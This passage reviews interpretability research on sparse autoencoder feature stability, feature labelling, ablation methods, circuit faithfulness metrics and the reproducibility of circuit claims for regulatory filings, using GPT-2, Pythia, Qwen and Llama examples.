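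Researchers choose an autoencoder's size deliberately. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, instead varied the random numbers from which training starts, which few would consider a choice. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same part of Pythia 160M, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They paired the features to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

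Only 42% of the features were shared. Among nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Not all the unshared features were noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the feature matched to it in the other run pointed in an almost unrelated direction.

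A feature that only one run finds is still a real direction in the activation space, and a researcher can ablate it and report what happens. But the result undermines the claim that this direction belongs to a uniquely correct set of parts of the network. Williams and colleagues think researchers should stop looking for "the One True Decomposition". Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which division is the true one, and on this view it is not a problem that a broad feature in a small autoencoder splits into several narrower features in a larger autoencoder. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take the opposite position in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, holding that a trained network contains a unique explanation of its own behaviour and that its features are unseen things to discover, like subatomic particles.

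The experiments don't refute Ayonrinde and Jaburi, because the autoencoder may be a poor instrument. But they mean that nobody can assume a feature is a natural part of the network just because an autoencoder found it. This matters most for selected-effect functions. The autoencoder's training rewards good reconstruction, so it provides no evidence that the network's training maintained the feature because of its effects.

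### Making features reproducible

The case for natural parts would be stronger if better training made all runs agree. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured agreement in more detail by training 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing some of the features that kept reappearing damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many of the unstable ones.

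The unstable features differed individually from run to run, but together they filled much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data built from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

The artificial case had a right answer, because the researchers had put the 20 directions there, and a further analysis recovered some of them. The autoencoders had not settled the question, so this was underdetermination rather than indeterminacy. We don't know whether a real network has definite directions within such a region, and Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that all unstable features arise in this way.

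More training helps up to a point. In their main setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. An older design that penalises the sum of the feature strengths had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK design of similar sparsity. A better method was to pool features from several runs, keep those that reappeared most often and train briefly from there. This gave more stable features with nearly the usual reconstruction quality, but it required training several autoencoders first.

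Other remedies have had mixed results:

- Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. Among features still in use, the strictly shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in one pair of autoencoders the number in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the count of shared features went from at most about 330 to about 600. They suspect that much of the benefit comes from having a smaller dictionary.
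- Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, fixed the inner product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions at one, which leaves training less room to wander. Runs agreed better and reconstruction improved too, though they tried this on only two fairly small models.
- *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reported much more stable features in vision models after building each feature from a fixed set of typical data points. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that all the runs had begun from the same decoder. An ordinary autoencoder given that head start agreed with itself even better, and when the archetypal runs began from different decoders, they converged more slowly than ordinary ones.

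Agreement between runs is therefore informative only if the runs could have disagreed. Good reconstruction is not a substitute for agreement. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on little data with one trained on 500 million tokens. In one design for Gemma-2-2B, an autoencoder trained on 50 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well, but only 29% of the features strictly matched. Looser matches can be quite misleading. In another design, a feature described as "medical topics, particularly cancer" was paired with one for mathematical expressions and code.

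A convincing description doesn't help either. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any features reappeared between runs, but automatically written descriptions of the features could still score well.

### How broad a label should be

Once researchers have chosen a feature, they usually name it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Suppose the top 20 are all recipes in French. The labels "recipes in French", "text in French" and "text in a Romance language" are each true of all 20, so a researcher can't choose between them by reading the texts more carefully.

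Testing a label on new text can help a researcher word it. A label's *precision* is the share of passages fitting the label that activate the feature. Its *recall* is the share of passages activating the feature that fit the label. In a made-up example, a researcher runs the model on 1,000 new passages, and the feature is active on 100 of them.

| Label | Passages that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall |
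|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes in French | 20 | 19 | 95% | 19% |
| Text in French | 110 | 88 | 80% | 88% |
| Text in a Romance language | 300 | 97 | 32% | 97% |

The narrow label has the highest precision and the broad label the highest recall. The middle label scores best if we weight the two measures equally, for instance by taking their harmonic mean, which is 0.32 for the narrow label, 0.84 for the middle one and 0.49 for the broad one. Equal weighting is not always appropriate, because someone who wants to use the feature to flag French recipes cares about different mistakes from someone who wants to know everything that ablating it might affect.

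The ranking also depends on what the researcher counts as active, and this decision is a small case of choosing a mapping from states to values. Suppose the researcher counts only strong activations, and these occur on 24 passages, all of them French and 18 of them recipes. "Recipes in French" now has a precision of 90% and a recall of 75%, while "text in French" has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 22%. The narrow label is now clearly better, although the feature hasn't changed. A careful label could combine both results, as in "French text, most strongly recipes".

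The choice of test passages also matters. If the sample had contained no Romance language other than French, the middling and broad labels would have scored the same. That tie would be mere underdetermination, because adding a few pages of Italian would break it.

Some common tests inflate the scores of broad labels. Paulo and Belrose scored each description on 100 texts where the feature was active and 100 where it wasn't. If the inactive texts are a random sample, the invented Romance-language label would correctly classify about 97 of the active texts and 77 of the inactive ones, or 87% overall. "Text in French" would score 93%. The gap looks small because the test contains as many active texts as inactive ones. In the original sample, inactive texts outnumber active ones by nine to one, so there are more false alarms for each correct detection.

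Sometimes no simple label has the right breadth. Paulo and Belrose mention autoencoders that have both a general feature for words starting with L and a specific one for "lion". The specific feature can activate on "lion" in place of the general one. The label "starts with L" is then wrong for the general feature, and the accurate label, "starts with L, except for lion", makes sense only to someone who knows what other features the autoencoder has.

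### What activates a feature and what it makes the model say

All of these labels describe what turns the feature on. But for a causal-role function, what the feature changes afterwards matters at least as much. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that is active on text about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model talked more about war. The feature seems to promote the word "war" in phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation alone would suggest.

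They compared three ways of writing such descriptions automatically. One gives a language model the texts that most activate the feature. Another multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that turns activations into word scores, and lists the words whose scores the feature raises and lowers. This takes little compute, but it ignores anything later layers do with the feature. The third amplifies the feature and records which words' scores change.

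They then tested each description against the feature's inputs and its effect on outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first five activated it more on average. For the output test, a judge read three sets of generated text, one written with this feature amplified and the others with random features amplified, and had to pick the set that fitted the description.

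Across thousands of features in four models, input-based descriptions generally did better on the input test and output-based descriptions did better on the output test, often by large margins (up to 15% to 30%). For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions from activating texts passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% and 74% for the two output-based methods. These figures measure how much worse each kind of description does on the other kind's test, not how often the two descriptions of a feature conflict. Many pairs are compatible, because the output description was often a more abstract version of the input one.

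Combining the two kinds of description usually helped. In Gemma-2, the combined descriptions beat the best single method by 6% to 10% on both tests. The exception was the input test for the Llama neurons, where a more elaborate input-based method did slightly better.

The input test is a weak check on a label's breadth, however. All three labels for the invented French feature would probably pass it. Even for "text in a Romance language", if the five sentences resembled the fitting passages in the sample, there would be about an 86% chance that at least one would activate the feature, and one could be enough to raise the average activation above that of five neutral sentences.

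*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts features by whether they do more to analyse the input or to affect the output. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, summarise it as finding that features rarely have both a high input score and a high output score.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's own experiments show that a feature's effect on the output may not have a single description. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that is most active where the model disclaims having human experiences. At the feature's normal strength, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. When the feature was amplified to a moderate setting, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At twice that setting, the disclaimers vanished rather than becoming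 more frequent.

They conclude that the label describes a range of activation, not what the feature causes. This is a fair warning about labels, but even the moderate setting added a vector about a third as long as the model's typical activation at that layer. If the feature never reaches such strengths without intervention, the philosopher's voice is an effect in an altered model, not part of what the feature does in normal use. An output description should therefore include the strengths at which it holds and, ideally, evidence that the feature reaches them on ordinary text.

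### Producers, users and the word "war"

The two kinds of description resemble the two sides of the dispute over the frog. Neander describes a detector by what it responds to, while Millikan describes it by what the users of its signal need. An autoencoder feature has a direction for each kind of description, since researchers use the encoder direction to detect a concept and the decoder direction to steer the model.

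But the resemblance is only partial. An output description of the splash of a beaver's tail would be "makes beavers dive". Millikan's rule starts from that effect and looks for the condition in which diving is useful, so the splash means danger. Similarly, "promotes the word 'war'" describes an effect of the business feature. In the training texts where promoting that word lowered the loss, "war" was presumably about to appear, so under her rule the feature would represent that "war" is about to appear.

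Giving an input description doesn't amount to applying Neander's rule either, because it lists what activates the feature without showing that training favoured the feature for responding to those inputs. Both descriptions report causal roles, and they are compatible, since the feature responds to business rivalry and also makes "war" more likely.

The descriptions conflict only when we ask what the feature *represents*. Williams and colleagues note that its content might depend on its relation to inputs, outputs, training examples or other internal states. For example, a model might process an article about two bakeries that compete on friendly terms and end up sharing an oven. The feature is active, and the model gives "war" too high a probability. If the feature represents business rivalry, it is accurate, and the error comes from how later layers used it. If it represents that "war" is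 about to appear, the feature itself is wrong.

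## Testing and reporting a function claim

Some pairs of descriptions, like the input and output descriptions of the "war" feature, are compatible. Others conflict, and an experiment can resolve some of those conflicts. A researcher with two descriptions of a component can work out which situation she is in as follows:

1. Write out both descriptions for the same component, sense of function, task and range of inputs. Some disagreements end here, because it turns out that people were describing different things.
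2. Look for an admissible input or intervention on which the descriptions predict different results. An input is admissible if it lies within the range that both descriptions cover. An intervention is admissible if the altered system is still enough like the original for the result to tell us about the original.
3. If there is such a test, run it.
4. If there isn't, ask whether the descriptions differ only in wording, in level (one describes the means and the other what they achieve) or in purpose (they help to explain different things). If so, report both.

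Two descriptions can pass all these tests and still differ on which of the component's responses count as errors. The researcher should then report both and say where they differ. A conclusion reached at this last step is provisional, because she may have overlooked a test.

### Two induction heads in one layer

GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, known as 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked why a model would have several heads that seem to do the same job. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B C and later A B again, and head 5.1 attends to C. Two descriptions of the head fit this text. It may be an ordinary induction head, which needs only an earlier B, or it may attend to C mainly when the token before B matches too.

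They predict different results when only B recurs. Kissane and colleagues made sequences of random tokens with repeated stretches of various lengths and measured each head's *induction score*, its average share of attention on the token that would continue the pattern. Head 5.1 scored below 0.3 when one token matched and above 0.7 with longer matches, while head 5.5 already scored about 0.7 with one. They then replaced A with a random token in real examples of longer matches, so that only B still matched. The score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. Head 5.5 is a useful control because both heads should have stopped doing induction if the replacement had simply made the text too strange for it.

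So the second description is better for head 5.1. Another possible description, that the head "helps the model continue repeated text", is at a different level, since attending to C is how the head would help. Both belong in the report, but the induction score measures only where the head attends. Showing that the head helps requires measuring the model's predictions.

The descriptions "responds to two matching tokens" and "responds to repeated phrases" are harder to tell apart. The words "of the" often recur by coincidence. If head 5.1 still attends to whatever followed the earlier "of the", then "two matching tokens" better describes what triggers it. But someone who thinks training shaped the head *for* continuing repeated phrases can call this response a mistake, like the frog's snap at a pellet, and more tests of the finished model won't refute that view.

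A separating test can change many things at once, as long as it preserves the property that matters under one of the descriptions. In the name task, induction heads send later heads a signal about where the repeated name first appeared. Kissane and colleagues proposed that the signal encodes whether that name came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John". They patched in the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from prompts with different names and extra text in two places, but with the same order around "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against zeroing those outputs. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. A signal that encoded only whether the name came first or second should have survived that change.

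Choosing between functional descriptions sometimes requires evidence from training. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses copying, which makes the model less overconfident. As descriptions of the finished model, these differ only in level, but they are competing explanations of why the head formed. McDougall and colleagues suggest examining the texts on which such a head reduces the loss most while it is forming. If the head forms because it curbs overconfidence, the model should be giving wrong tokens very high probabilities in those texts.

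*Copying Before Suppression* reports that a different model, Pythia 160M, gave average probabilities of only 2.4% to the wrong name and 1.2% to the right one when it was at its worst on the name task. Transplanting the mature suppressing head's weights into early versions of three Pythia models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought. This is further evidence for the copying explanation in those models, though only on one task.

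### What an ablation removes

The way a researcher ablates a component can decide which description her test supports. Write the component's output on input $x$ as

$$A(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where $\mu$ is its average over some reference set of inputs and $\delta(x)$ is what is particular to this input. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out, *zero ablation* removes both parts, whereas *mean ablation* removes only $\delta(x)$. *Resampling ablation* replaces the output with the component's output on another input, so it keeps $\mu$ but exchanges one $\delta$ for another.

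Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 9 and 11 and averages 10. On an input where it is 11, mean ablation lowers it by 1 and resampling by at most 2, but zero ablation lowers it by 11, to a value that later layers have never received from the neuron.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which this can harm the model. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one or in a way they never treated any training input. To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage:

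$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}(M_a(x),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between the two. Fixing the component at the constant $a$ removes all of its information about the input.

For the median component on the name task, this *optimal ablation* did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Li and Janson attribute the other methods' extra damage to spoofing. The methods also rank components differently. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with one based on replacement values from nearly identical prompts with unrelated names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resampling ablation, and 0.590 for zero ablation. A list of the most important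 heads based on zero ablation may therefore differ considerably from lists based on the other methods.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons for which the ablation methods give conflicting results. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons for their effect under zero ablation. Zeroing them lowered the right option's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But mean ablation of the selected neurons had almost no effect, and neither did resampling their activations from other capital questions. Those activations hardly varied between questions. A typical activation was 2.53 in size and deviated from the neuron's average by only 0.12.

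Someone who had run only the zero ablation might have concluded that these neurons store the answer. The other ablations instead support the description that the neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on. Supplying that signal may still be a causal-role function, just as a radio's power supply contributes to reception without selecting the station.

The direction of an effect can also depend on how a component is ablated. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers and asked them to label a fifth by the same hidden rule. Some heads, which Wang calls writers, support the right label. When the rule was whether the sum was divisible by a certain number, Pythia 1B's accuracy was 54.6% with the writers intact. Zeroing their outputs cut accuracy to 31.2%, while replacing the outputs with their averages raised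 it to 63.4%.

The conclusion also depends on the metric. Both ablations lowered the average log-probability advantage of the right label, by 0.99 and 0.40. Accuracy records only which label is more probable, so it can rise while this average falls if many prompts shift slightly towards the right label and a few shift a long way towards the wrong one. Under mean ablation, the average therefore supports the claim that these heads help the model answer correctly, while accuracy contradicts it.

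### How faithful a circuit appears

The same choices affect tests of whole circuits. To measure *faithfulness*, researchers ablate everything outside a circuit and see how much of the model's performance remains. The circuit for the name task originally scored 87%, meaning that it preserved 87% of the full model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind such a score:

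- how finely to divide the model;
- whether to ablate components, the connections between them, or whole paths;
- which replacement values to use;
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one;
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

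Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method in tests of the name circuit and got much higher scores when they ablated connections instead of whole components. Scores were lower with resampling than with mean ablation, and lower when they ablated at every token position than when they ablated only at the positions the circuit specifies. Some combinations gave scores below 0% or above 100%. The median score was well over 100% when they ablated connections at specific positions, the test that best matches the original hypothesis about the circuit.

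A circuit's score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 1.5. If we average first, the circuit preserves 1.75 out of 2.5, or 70%. If we compute each prompt's percentage first, we get 50% and 150%, which average to 100%. The original study averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first.

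A better method may not reveal one true circuit, because different ablations can give different results even when the network's program is known. Miller and colleagues studied a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program instead of training it. At each position, the program outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection in the network carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Resampling replaces this information with an identical copy, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation removes the information and the program fails.

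Both results are correct. The connection belongs to the circuit if the task includes working out positions, but not if the task takes positions as given. As Miller and colleagues put it, "The ablation partly determines the task." For the name task, they recommend zero ablation to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation to study how it then selects between Mary and John.

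### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Even with a suitable intervention, changing a model's answer doesn't show that the researcher has found the only neurons that could change it. Yavuz began with a demonstration by the company Goodfire, in which Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When researchers removed 18 neurons, it answered "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons didn't have this effect. But the demonstration didn't show whether all 18 were necessary or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

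Yavuz wrote 20 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the simpler question of who the main character is. Twelve neurons have $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, few enough to test them all.

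| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer changed by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answer changed by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that changed "Scar" to "Simba" | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions where two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

Here the answer counted as changed if the first token of the intermediate name ended up scoring higher than the first token of the right answer. For some questions, a single neuron was enough to change the answer. The claim "these 12 neurons change the answer" is therefore true, but it gives little information about which of them are needed.

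Alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. Yavuz measured confidence as the right answer's lead in score over the intermediate name before any intervention. A lead of 4 makes the right answer about 55 times as probable as the intermediate name. Across the three models, intervening on the full group changed the answer to 28 questions. Two non-overlapping subsets could each change the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the lead was below 4, compared with 4 of the 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, and therefore calls this result exploratory.

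We should expect this pattern if the neurons' effects add up and all push the same way. Two subsets with no neurons in common can then each overcome the lead only if the whole group could overcome twice that lead. A narrower lead makes this condition easier to meet, even if the neurons' effects stay the same. The number of alternatives therefore partly reflects how close the model was to changing its answer, not only how the effect is distributed among the neurons.

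The neurons were more specific to their own questions than the constant signal was to capitals. Their median effect was 1.5 to 1.9 times the lead on their own questions and at most 0.18 times the lead on other questions. But patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question removed most of the lead in the median case, so some of the effect came from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba".

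The study covers only small models and the last token of each prompt. It looks for alternatives only among the 12 neurons already selected, so there may be others outside that set. Yavuz recommends that anyone reporting such a group include a control with activations from comparable inputs, the sizes of the subsets that suffice, and the model's original lead.

### Two analysts and one filing

Mahale asked what happens when people have to rely on such findings. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. If a provider bases its explanation on a circuit, a second competent analyst with the same system and tools should reach a compatible conclusion.

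Mahale studied the name task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices: the objective used to find a circuit, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published work. The plan, fixed in advance, contained 18,480 combinations, but one objective failed to run, leaving 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced a claim.

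A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. All nine possible statements occurred. If $n_c$ of the $N$ analyses produce statement $c$, the chance that two different analyses disagree is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

If ten analyses split six to four, $F$ would be 53%. Mahale found an $F$ of 73.2%, compared with about 89% for an even split among nine statements. The two most common statements were "early layers, distributed" (41.1%) and "late layers, sparse" (28.5%), which place the same behaviour at opposite ends of the model.

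Making everyone use the same metric reduced disagreement more than standardising any other choice, but 59.4% of pairs still disagreed. Much of the remaining disagreement reflected differences in circuit size. When Mahale dropped size from the statements, leaving only "early", "middle" or "late", and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about where in the model the behaviour was.

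At equal size, with the full statements, 27.5% of pairs of discovered circuits disagreed, compared with 42.3% for random sets of connections. Without holding size fixed, the discovered circuits disagreed more often than the random ones, at 73.2% compared with 67.7%. A random circuit with 1,000 or more connections touches every component and always yields the same statement. About 45% of the circuits were that large, which lowered the disagreement rate for the random ones.

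Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits for their copying task, and their smaller study of subject–verb agreement suggested the same. One could therefore object that, if Mahale's circuits are also interchangeable, the analysts may be describing equally good versions of one mechanism.

Mahale replies that the circuits don't behave alike, because they tended to succeed equally often but not on the same examples. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on a given example 60% of the time, but chance would produce nearly all of this agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

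This shows that the circuits are not all interchangeable, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for the task. The smallest circuits were right only about half the time, so many may be poor accounts of anything the model does. The largest were right about 95% of the time and agreed on 92% of examples, which is close to interchangeable for some purposes. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select. This should reduce disagreement due to chance, but probably not disagreement due to different metrics.

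Mahale proposes a criterion for when such a claim is fit to file. The provider lists the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, and runs the combinations. The claim is *filable* at a tolerance of $\alpha$ if the most common statement's share meets

$$\max_c \frac{n_c}{N} \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The provider also reports the rate of disagreement, how many analyses produced no claim, and how the results vary with factors such as circuit size. At the loosest tolerance Mahale considers, 20%, the most common statement needs an 80% share, so 41.1% falls far short. Even the simplest version, with only two possible statements for the affected person, reached only 72.9%.

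The criterion is Mahale's proposal and not part of the Act. Its main advantage is that a regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. But the analyses could share a flaw and all support the same wrong statement. Providers could also pass by making their statements vague, or by listing many slight variations of methods that agree. So a regulator would still have to judge whether the statement is informative and whether the list of choices is fair.

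The percentages come from one model and one task, and Mahale says the effect of scale is unknown. A replication on Pythia 160M had a fixed plan but had not been run as of August 2026. In the surviving analyses, one metric produced a claim in almost every case and another in only 22%, so just over half of all the claims came from a single metric.

### A form for reporting a function

Most of the disagreements above would be easier to see if researchers stated their choices next to the claim. The form below lists those choices for Kissane and colleagues' result about head 5.1.

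| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Attention head 5.1 in GPT-2 small |
| Sense of function | Causal role in the finished model, with no claim about why training produced the head |
| Task and inputs | Finding the continuation of repeated text, in random token sequences and in real text where at least two tokens match |
| Mapping | The head "finds the continuation" to the extent that it attends to the token that followed the earlier match (the induction score) |
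| Intervention | Replace the first of the two matching tokens with a random one; the score falls from 0.55 to 0.05 |
| Rivals tested | "One matching token is enough": rejected as the main description of head 5.1, since head 5.5 still scored 0.43 after the same change. Not separated: "for two-token matches" and "for repeated phrases", which disagree about whether a response to a coincidental match is an error |

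The resulting claim is only that, on these inputs, head 5.1 finds the continuation of repeated text mainly when at least two tokens match. If the researcher had ablated the head, they would also have to report the replacement value, the reference set and the metric in the intervention field. For a circuit, they would have to report there whether the test kept only the selected connections or all the outgoing connections of the selected components.

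A completed form covers one function, so a component may need several forms. Kissane and colleagues looked at the ten features most closely associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, and found only 14 heads whose features all seemed related. Head 10.2, for example, copies digits in text like "Image 2/8... Image 5/8" and also helps to complete web addresses. On both tasks, ablating it raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer, so it would need a separate form for each task.
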